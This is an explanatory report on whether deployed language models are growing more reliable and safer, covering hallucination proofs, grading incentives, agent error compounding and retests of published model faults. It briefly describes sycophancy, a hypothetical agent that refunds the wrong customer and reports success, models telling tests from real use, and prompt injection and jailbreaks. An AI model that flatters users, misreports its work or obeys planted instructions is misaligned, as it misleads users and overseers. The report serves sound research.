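# Are deployed language models becoming more reliable and safer, and would more research help?

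## What reliability and safety gains are and why they are disputed

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and generates text in response to what a user types. A deployed model is a language model that is available to customers or the public, including the filters, tools and instructions its provider serves with it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts.

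Deployed language models make mistakes, and some of the mistakes do harm. Lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that never existed, and patients have received bad medical advice. Informed people disagree about whether each new generation of models makes fewer mistakes and does less harm than the last, and about whether more research would improve the next one. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the same words for different things.

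### From training data to a working product

Bengio and colleagues divide the making of a model into six stages, and developers can reduce errors or harm at each of them. In the first stage, developers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and discard material they do not want a model to learn from. Leaving out texts on biological threats, for example, can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge of them. Filtering seems to work better against a broad field of knowledge than against one narrow behavior, and filters make errors when they run over so much text.

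Pre-training, the first pass over the text, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It gives the model its general knowledge, and larger models tend to hallucinate less, meaning they present fewer false or unsupported statements as fact. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test called HalluHard, in which researchers in Switzerland and Germany asked a range of models 950 questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. Without web search, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model hallucinated in 79.5 per cent of cases and its large Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, in about 60 per cent.

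Post-training then shapes how the model answers and behaves. In one common method, people rate answers and the training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. In another, a program checks answers, such as the solution to a sum, and the training rewards correct ones. Developers also collect jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse, and train the model to resist them. Post-training can also create faults. Raters often like to hear that they are right, so training on their ratings can produce sycophancy, in which the model agrees with or flatters users instead of telling them the truth or giving good advice. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users disputed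 them.

The fourth stage turns the model into a system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that surrounds GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, filters and web access. Filters can block harmful requests or answers. Search can supply facts that the model lacks, and in HalluHard it cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60 to about 30 per cent. The Decoder reports that, with search, errors on the research questions in which the cited source did not exist fell from 38.6 to 7 per cent, while those in which the source did not support the claim fell from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. A user who checked only that a reference was real would have missed most of the remaining errors.

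Tools also give language models new ways to cause harm. An agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to complete a task, and it may send an email or delete a file before anyone has looked at its work. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they try to redirect the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document it will read.

At release, the provider decides who may use the system and how closely to supervise it. It can require a person to approve an agent's riskier steps, or confine the agent to a closed environment. A company that lets people download the model gives up much of this control, since it cannot recall the copies and users can remove safeguards more easily. After release, providers study user feedback, adjust filters, partly retrain the model and connect it to new databases. The same product can therefore behave differently in March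 and in June, which complicates any comparison of old systems with new ones.

### Accuracy, reliability and safety

Accuracy is the share of tasks or questions that a system gets right on average. Reliability is how consistently the system performs across repeated runs and small changes in conditions, and how well it signals when it is likely to fail. A system is safer when it causes harm less often and less severely, whether through misuse, its own conduct or accident.

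Suppose an airline uses an agent to answer customers. The old version handles 80 requests in 100 correctly. The 20 it can't handle are always changes to group bookings, and it passes those customers to staff. The new version handles 90 in 100, but its ten failures are unpredictable, so a request that succeeds on Monday may fail on Tuesday. Sometimes the agent refunds the wrong customer and reports success. Accuracy has risen by ten percentage points, while reliability and safety have fallen. The airline may even need more staff, because they used to deal with 20 known cases and now have to check all 100.

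This example uses invented numbers to illustrate a real pattern. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark that the British fact-checking organisation runs on chatbots. For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, its researchers asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day. The answers were usually right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. But when asked what year England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days, correctly counting the women's team, and gave the outdated answer of 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thought the real problem was that the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

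His complaint is about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of them are correct. A related skill is abstention, declining to answer when the model lacks the answer. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, sent chatbots more than 22,000 prompts about public services such as tax and benefits. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct, but that the chatbots attempted every query and rarely stated that they lacked an answer.

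An average can also hide a failure on one type of question. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues asked ChatGPT whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals, repeating every question ten times. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports that accuracy rose from 76.5 per cent in mid-2024 to 80 per cent in mid-2025, and that the share of hypotheses ChatGPT judged correctly all ten times rose from 66.3 to 72.9 per cent. But ChatGPT remained poor at identifying unsupported hypotheses, doing so only 13.6 per cent of the time in the first year and 16.4 per cent in the second.

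Researchers define reliability and safety differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their definitions from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They treat safety as one part of reliability and define it as limiting the damage from failures on legitimate tasks, which leaves out deliberate attacks. Bengio and colleagues also include malicious misuse. A model could become safer under the narrower definition and still be just as easy to jailbreak.

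### Three questions that people run together

Bengio and colleagues judge that AI systems generally became more reliable during 2025 and that hallucinations became less likely, although mistakes stayed common on complex tasks. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, much less than accuracy. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a more recent analysis, which has not been peer reviewed. Researchers took 50 strange behaviours that scientific publications had described in earlier models and tried the original prompts on 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared in the newer models, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to approve of whatever the user prefers. These findings can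 all be true because they concern different failures.

Whether companies put enough effort into improvement is a separate question, and partly one of values, because the answer depends on what standard counts as "enough". Companies do have a commercial incentive to make their products dependable. Rabanser and colleagues cite a survey of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. For example, a person whose face appears in a fake intimate image is usually not a customer of the company whose system made it. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, and add that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose business to a less cautious rival. Companies could therefore put enough effort into fixing the errors that paying users notice, but too little into preventing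 harm to third parties.

The remaining dispute is about whether present methods are near their limit. A plateau is a marked slowing or halt of improvement on a stated measure, and the choice of measure matters. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft of the study of agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They do not believe that projection, and expect the step from 90 to 99 per cent to be about as hard as the step from 99 to 99.9. If they are right, about the same amount of work will raise reliability by nine percentage points in the first step and by only 0.9 points in the second. A chart of reliability percentages will then seem to flatten even though each step cuts the failure rate to a tenth of what it was.

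Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Models may have improved a great deal while companies neglected cheap ways of improving them further. If current methods were nearly exhausted, that would be a reason not to spend more on them, and perhaps a reason to look for new ones.

### Four meanings of "more research"

Much AI research aims to make models more capable in general, for example through larger training runs or longer step-by-step reasoning. This may also reduce errors, but that is not guaranteed. The Decoder reports that the average hallucination rate in HalluHard fell from 71.8 per cent for GPT-5 to 53.8 per cent for the later GPT-5.2 Thinking. However, Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways of doing the same task.

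Targeted research addresses a specific reliability or safety failure. Examples include training a model against known jailbreaks and teaching it to say when it is unsure. Rabanser and colleagues suggest agents that try different strategies during development but follow one fixed plan once deployed. At least in defence against attackers, such work is limited because a repair covers only the failures that developers already know about. Bengio and colleagues describe a contest in which developers train against each new attack and attackers then find another.

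Others place their hope in foundational research, which is not tied to a particular product. It studies how models learn and function, and might lead to different designs. Supporters can point out that developers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did, and that computer scientists cannot yet give the kind of numerical assurance against a specific failure that other safety-critical industries expect. Some methods promise firmer guarantees, but Bengio and colleagues report that these methods rely on assumptions and rarely perform as well as ordinary models.

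People can also learn from deployment by monitoring systems and investigating incidents. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only during use. This research requires access to records that companies often keep private.

The categories of research overlap. For example, training a model to reason in steps is capability work, but it can also reduce hallucinations. Even so, evidence that one kind of research helps is weak evidence that the others do, so people cannot resolve a dispute about "more research" until they say which kind they mean.

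### The missing comparison case

Suppose a company's 2026 model hallucinates half as often as its 2025 model. During the year the company used more computing power, improved its data, added web search and assigned a team to reduce hallucinations. Measuring the team's contribution would require a second 2026 model, identical except that it was built without the team's work. Companies don't build that second model, so no one can tell from the fall in errors alone how much the targeted research added.

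Experiments can supply the comparison on a smaller scale. Researchers change one thing in a model's training and compare the result with the original. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. The comparison showed that the warmth training caused the additional errors, which the standard tests would not have revealed.

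Knowing what past research achieved would not settle whether a funder should support the next team. That team may find that its predecessors have already fixed the easy faults, or it may inherit better tools and progress faster. Nor does a poor record prove that a problem is intractable. Rabanser and colleagues observe that calibration and safety, in their narrow sense, have improved noticeably while consistency has improved little, and they take this as a sign that developers deliberately worked on calibration and safety. On that reading, consistency has lagged because it received too little attention. This is a reasonable guess, but it remains a guess without information on what developers tried.

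### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof can show that certain errors are unavoidable, or avoidable, under stated assumptions, but it cannot show that a deployed model satisfies those assumptions. Testing older and newer models on the same tasks gives the most direct evidence of change, but does not identify the cause. Scores also mislead when test questions have leaked into the training data, or when a model can tell a test from real use, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. A controlled experiment identifies a cause, but only for the models and changes tested.

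Observing systems in everyday use can reveal problems that test designers did not foresee. Bengio and colleagues mention a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. But users, tasks and models all change at once, and many failures go unreported. Company records, including system cards (developers' published reports on a model's tests at its release), contain details that outsiders cannot get elsewhere, but the company chooses what to disclose. Trend data can show that improvement on a given measure has slowed, but not that it will stay slow. Expert surveys are useful mainly where no measurements exist yet. They record what informed people expect and how much they disagree, but the experts may share the same mistaken assumption.

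## Mathematical arguments about how far errors can fall

One mathematical argument derives a minimum rate of hallucination from the way developers pre-train language models. Another shows how small chances of failure compound over a long task. Both rest on assumptions that a deployed model may not meet, though people cite them as proof that reliability has a ceiling.

### Why training on true text still produces false statements

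Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model, meaning one that has been pre-trained but not yet post-trained, will make some errors even if its training text contains none. The main step in their proof is showing that generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech.

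Take every plausible statement of some kind, such as a claim about a birthday, and call the set of valid statements V and the set of errors E. The model gives each statement a probability. Anyone can then turn the model into a judge by accepting a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejecting it otherwise. To test the judge, mix valid statements from the training distribution with an equal number of errors picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

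model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more wrong answers than valid ones. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures how far the model's output departs from its training text, as the difference between the shares of each that lie above the judge's threshold. If the judge errs on 15 per cent of statements and δ is one percentage point, at least 28 per cent of what the model generates about birthdays will be false.

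The proof covers two kinds of mistake by the judge. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and so generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the test. If the judge rejects valid statements, much of the training text lies below that threshold, and a model whose output resembles its training text must have a similar share of its output there. Valid statements can make up only a little of that share, because there are few of them and each has a very low probability, so the rest consists of false statements.

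Pre-training tends to keep δ small. It rewards the model for giving high probability to the training text, and if the model gave too much or too little probability to everything above the threshold, a simple rescaling would improve its score. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a form of calibration, but it differs from the calibration of stated confidence, and a model can have either without the other.

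### Facts that appear only once

The judge can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns. Birthdays follow none, so a model that has never seen a particular birthday cannot work it out. For such arbitrary facts Kalai and colleagues derive a floor from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

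hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once among 100 million examples, and δ is zero, the floor is about 18 per cent. It approaches about 19.5 per cent as N grows.

The singleton rate matters because of a result by Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, she should expect about 20 per cent of her next sightings to be of new species. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts the text missed. A model whose output resembles its training text will state birthdays as often as the text does, including birthdays it has never seen, and it will get nearly all of the unseen ones wrong.

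Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They assumed that the model generates text without a prompt, that each training document contains at most one arbitrary fact and no falsehoods, and that unseen claims are on average equally likely to be true. Their example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once, a model that matches its training text will invent about half the lunches it describes. A larger training set may not help, because in many kinds of data the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

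Their result doesn't explain why early chatbots invented books and articles, because real ones usually appear many times on web pages and in reference lists. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, explains that a neural network can store such facts poorly even when the training text repeats them. Better models can remove errors of this type, which fits the finding, reported by UA.News, that newer models have almost stopped inventing academic references.

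Mistakes in counting letters are another example of errors caused by a poor model rather than a missing fact. Language models process text in chunks, so DEEPSEEK may reach the model as D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Storchan, in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, points out that reasoning works here because the answer follows from the question. Reasoning would not help a model find a stranger's birthday, which can't be worked out from the question.

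### How a deployed model can escape the floor

Storchan also reads the work as showing that hallucinations are inherent in the statistical design of language models, which goes further than the proofs do. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues limit the claim to base models. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

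Such a system has a large δ in the formula, which removes the floor on errors, because it abstains far more often than the people who wrote the training text and its output no longer resembles that text. Post-training can move a language model in the same direction, but the model then answers fewer questions, including some it would have got right. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, said in comments reported by IBM Think that a model that always says it doesn't know isn't very useful either.

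Retrieval is another way to avoid these errors, because a search can find a birthday that appeared once in the training text or not at all. Kalai and Vempala say that even a database built only from the training text could help, since it stores rare facts more dependably than the model does. They also see no statistical reason why a model must misreport a document a user gives it, because a program could check the answer against the document and discard mistakes. In practice the checking has to be good, since models in the HalluHard test still made many unsupported claims when they could search the web.

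Tools such as calculators remove errors on problems that a known procedure can solve, but they cannot make every problem solvable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a securely encrypted message, which no ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time, however capable the model running on it. A model can still avoid giving a false answer to such a problem by abstaining.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

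Abstaining is an easy way for models to avoid errors, and Kalai and colleagues argue that models don't do it more often because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the score and may raise it. Of ten popular tests they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

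Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model abstains while the other guesses and is right a quarter of the time. Ordinary grading gives the cautious model 60 and the guesser 70, although the guesser also gave users 30 false answers.

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect a score of

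p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 by mistake.) For a model that is 50 per cent sure, the expected score from answering is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so it should abstain and score zero. Under ordinary grading, the same model's expected score from guessing would be +0.5. In the two-model example, the cautious model would still score 60, but the guesser would fall to −20.

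Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive with 4,326 factual questions and four models available in late 2025. They had each model answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For xAI's Grok 4, correct answers fell from 49 to 36 per cent, while wrong answers fell from about 47 to about 15 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this change, though many users would welcome it.

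When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the double check improved the scores of all four models. It helped even when errors carried no penalty, because the models then used their two attempts to pick the better answer instead of abstaining. But the models were still overconfident when told the rule. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no double check, every model scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

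The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute. The claim about developers is weaker, because the experiment does not measure how much companies rely on accuracy when they train and select models, and a company could use a different score internally. Stated penalties also make the test artificial, as the authors acknowledge, because users seldom tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers.

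Changing pre-training instead would be riskier. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, told IBM Think that developers could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction at that stage. But he said this might make the model worse overall, because nobody fully understands why predicting the next word works so well.

### Proofs that some failure always exists

Ziwei Xu and others reach the broader conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that a language model meant to solve every problem must be wrong on some inputs. They treat a model as a computable procedure and the truth as a computable function that assigns a correct output to every input, and no single procedure can learn all such functions. A model cannot avoid hallucinating by abstaining, because the paper counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination. But few users would call "I don't know" a hallucination,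 and the proof does not show how often people would encounter the inputs on which the model fails.

Yotam Wolf and others make a comparable argument about safety training in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They argue that if training makes a harmful kind of answer rarer but still possible, some prompt will bring it out, and longer prompts can do so more dependably. They assume that the model behaves like a blend of well-behaved and badly behaved parts, and that a prompt can shift the balance between them. Their result concerns only the model. A provider can still limit prompt length or put a filter between the model and the user, though the filter may have its own weaknesses.

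This kind of existence proof matters more for safety than for accuracy, because an attacker will look for the input that makes the model fail, while a user who asks ordinary questions may never come across it.

### How errors multiply over a long task

Agents face a further difficulty because they can fail at any step of a long task. If an agent succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time, and all of 100 steps must succeed, its chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Cutting the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises that chance to about 90 per cent. An improvement that is barely noticeable on a test of single steps can therefore make a large difference on long tasks.

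This calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the task and that the steps are independent, meaning that the chance of failing at one does not depend on what happened at the others. Self-correction can lower the failure rate without making the steps dependent. For example, an agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors before moving on would fail at 0.1 per cent of steps instead of 1 per cent.

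The steps of a task are no longer independent when the agent can go back and correct earlier work. A failed check at step 80 may expose a bug from step 12, which the agent then fixes, so not every step has to succeed the first time. A reliable check at the end can also help a great deal, because the agent can start again if its work fails. An agent with a 37 per cent chance of success that can start again twice will finish about 75 per cent of the time if the three attempts are independent. They often won't be, since an agent that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail in the same way each time. Dependence between steps can also make success less likely, as when one unnoticed error spoils the work built on it.

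### The constant-failure-rate model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the idea of compounding to data from METR, a research organisation that gives agents software and research tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for them. METR summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in this human time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. The agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50 per cent time horizon. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work would have a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

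The horizon for any other success rate p is the 50 per cent horizon multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). For 80 per cent this gives 0.322, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50 per cent horizon | If the 50 per cent horizon is one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 0.322 | 19 minutes |
| 90 per cent | 0.152 | 9 minutes |
| 99 per cent | 0.0145 | 52 seconds |
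| 99.9 per cent | 0.0014 | 5 seconds |

On this model, an agent's 99 per cent horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after its 50 per cent horizon does. Ord, who assumed a doubling every seven months, put the delay at about four years. Faster doubling would shorten the delay in proportion.

The model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, though it has one adjustable number instead of two. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR study that supplied the data, reported 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, whereas a constant failure rate predicts about three times shorter. People's results also departed from the model. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Given that result, a constant rate predicts about 6 per cent success at 12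 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures may combine results from people of different ability.

### Whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on

Ord withdrew the constant failure rate as his best guess in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A newer analysis had fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k; the failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. For every model k was below 1, and for most it was near 0.6; for people it was about 0.37. At k = 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon would be only about 0.15 of the 50 per cent horizon. High reliability would be further off than the table suggests, though agents would do better on very long tasks. Ord added that METR's own curve fits slightly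 better than the Weibull and gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long. At the reliability that much useful work requires, the estimate depends mostly on which curve the analyst chooses.

A curve may also fall because some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose half of a set of tasks have a 10 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half 1 per cent. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5 per cent. After 30 minutes most attempts at the riskier tasks have failed, so the average risk among those still running is about 1.5 per cent, although no task has become safer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that constant rates like these can fully account for a curve of METR's type if its 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. The ratios that Kwa and colleagues measured meet that condition, so the apparent decline is not evidence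 that agents recover from their mistakes.

Zhao's alternative is to run the same tasks repeatedly. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a task should be as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the risk of failure falls as the work proceeds, the longer task should be easier than two successes, because failure is less likely in its second half than in its first. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising risk. The newer release gave weaker support for a rising risk, and none when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, leaving out those with estimated times.

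This is a preprint by a single author, who states that AI assistants did much of the derivation. Its conclusions depend on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as that repeated runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Even a clear result could mean either that errors compound as an agent works or that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for agents. To separate these explanations, Zhao proposes running agents many times on versions of the same task cut off at several lengths.

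## Repeated tests of factual accuracy and flattery

Researchers give older and newer models the same test to find out whether this year's chatbot makes fewer mistakes than last year's, which proofs and fitted curves can't show. Most tests of factual accuracy show improvement, although some faults have hardly changed, and the results on sycophancy are more mixed.

### Fifty published findings, tested again

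The retest that UA.News described comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which tested 50 published findings again on 20 newer models. The two Stanford researchers chose widely cited findings, most of them about faults and biases. Eight developers released the models between July 2024 and September 2026. The models range from small to large, and only some are open for anyone to download.

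For each finding, Queen and Zou scored the strength of the effect in the newer models relative to the original paper, where 1 means equally strong and 0 means no effect. They fitted a trend line to the scores by release date and read off its value for 30 September 2026. A finding counts as expired if that value is 0.2 or less, even if the effect is still strong in some models.

| Verdict | Findings | Share | What they concern |
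|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44 per cent | Mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of a long text, inventing references and abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34 per cent | Inventing names of software packages, hallucinating on niche subjects, losing track of instructions over several messages, some social biases |
| Persists | 8 | 16 per cent | Mostly preferences and judgement |
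| Strengthened | 3 | 6 per cent | Favouring the model's own writing, praising what the user prefers, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

Expired findings lasted about 16 months after publication on average, according to UA.News. A tendency to overcomplicate simple math problems was gone about six weeks after researchers described it, while a tendency to disproportionately describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

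Invented references are the clearest case of improvement. In 2023 Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews, and found that 55 per cent of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invented a reference, though some models still do. A finding counts as expired if the rate falls to a fifth of its original level, which here would still leave 11 per cent of references fake, so this result is stronger evidence of improvement than the verdict alone. Even so, the number of fake references in published papers has risen, to at least 146,932 in 2025 by the conservative estimate of Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*.

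Of the three effects that grew, a model's preference for its own writing matters most for research, because researchers now use language models to grade other language models. A grader that favours text like its own will score some models too highly. Models' growing praise for whatever the user prefers is a problem for anyone who wants an honest opinion of a draft or plan. Uneven random numbers matter little in conversation, but they would bias a sample that someone asked a model to draw.

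### How much weight the verdicts can bear

Queen and Zou posted their study online on 2 November 2026 without peer review. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary published the next day, Turner (2026) defends this choice, arguing that months of review would have made the results stale. He cites an April 2026 article that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Turner is right about the delay, but Queen and Zou had to rebuild 50 different experiments, and a small departure from the original prompt or scoring could make an effect look weaker than it is. They ran reproduction checks to guard against this, but outsiders have not yet examined those checks.

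Striking findings also tend to shrink when retested, even if the model hasn't changed. Papers that report large effects are more likely to become famous, and large measured effects are often partly luck. Suppose a model gives in to mistaken users 30 per cent of the time, and several teams measure this with small samples. If one team happens to get 40 per cent, its paper will probably be cited most. A later team that finds the true figure of 30 per cent may then conclude that the rate has fallen by a quarter, although the model is the same.

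Luck of this size could explain some of the 17 weakened findings, but it's a poor explanation for an effect that shrank by four fifths. It also can't explain any fall between the older and the newer of the 20 models, because an inflated original figure lowers all their scores in the same proportion.

Developers may have trained their models on the famous failures. Once thousands of people have mocked a chatbot for miscounting the letters in a word, the right answer is all over the internet, and a developer can easily add similar examples to post-training. The model could then pass the published test but keep the underlying weakness. The verdicts offer slight evidence of this. Invented references, by far the best known of three similar kinds of false statement, have expired, while invented software packages and false statements about niche subjects have only weakened.

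A more innocent explanation, though, is that a better model can remember well-known papers, which appear repeatedly in the training text, but not rare facts. New prompts aimed at the same weaknesses would help distinguish narrow repairs from general improvement.

The choice of findings also limits what the verdicts mean. All 50 come from papers published by late 2025, so the study cannot detect faults that first appeared in later models. An old list of faults will tend to get shorter even if new faults arise. The study also weights all findings equally, whether they concern counting letters or leaking private details from a meeting. The 44 per cent therefore measures how quickly knowledge about models goes out of date, and doesn't mean that models make 44 per cent fewer errors.

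### Real sources that don't support the claim

*HalluHard* tests language models with questions on law, research, medicine and programming. Its designers, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), tell the models to cite a source for their factual claims, and a second language model writes follow-up questions. The test catches both invented sources and false attributions to real ones.

In the first three fields, a grading program samples up to five claims from each answer and searches for the cited sources, reading the full text where it can, including PDFs. It checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. If not, the claim counts as a hallucination. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader instead looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and a single one is enough to fail the whole answer.

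A true statement with the wrong source attached counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 30 per cent does not mean that 30 per cent of the statements are false. The grader is a language model, GPT-5-mini, and it makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand, and the grader agreed with them 97 per cent of the time on whether a source existed and about 88 per cent of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time on whether a source supported the claim. Small gaps between models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

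These are the hallucination rates that Fan and colleagues measured, in per cent:

| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Research | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 36.8 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 |
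| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 |

Without search, the average for OpenAI's models falls from 85.1 to 53.8 per cent, but only part of this is progress over time. The difference in size between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5, which belong to the same generation, accounts for 13 of the 31 points. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 accounts for another 13, and step-by-step reasoning for the remaining 5. Between the two "thinking" versions, the gain from one generation to the next is 11 points, a real improvement within one product line that appears in all four fields.

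More reasoning doesn't always reduce hallucination. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4 per cent of claims with no reasoning, 28.8 per cent at low effort, 33.5 per cent at medium and 25.7 per cent at high. Fan and colleagues note that models that reason more tend to write longer and more detailed answers, with more claims that can be wrong.

Long conversations add to the errors models make when citing sources, because a model reads its own earlier answers before it writes the next one. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming, by contrast, errors became rarer as the conversation went on. Users began by asking for a whole program and ended by asking about one function, which left less for the model to make up.

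### Why search repairs references better than content

Search lowers the rate of invented sources much more than the rate of unsupported claims. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent, a fall of about three quarters. The share with unsupported content fell from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent, less than a third. Claude Opus 4.5 improved more on content than GPT-5.2-thinking did, but its proportional improvement was also larger on references than on content.

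A search engine returns the titles and addresses of real documents, so a model that copies one of them cites a real source. But to know what the document says, the model has to open it and read the right passage. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models in the test could not open from the links their search returned. Training does not supply the missing information either, because a paper's title appears on many web pages while its detailed results may appear only in the paper.

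The two developers' results may also differ because their models retrieved different sources. Claude cited encyclopaedic sources more often, while GPT more often found research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why GPT had more trouble with content. A specialist might still prefer research papers, so a lower hallucination rate doesn't always mean a more useful answer.

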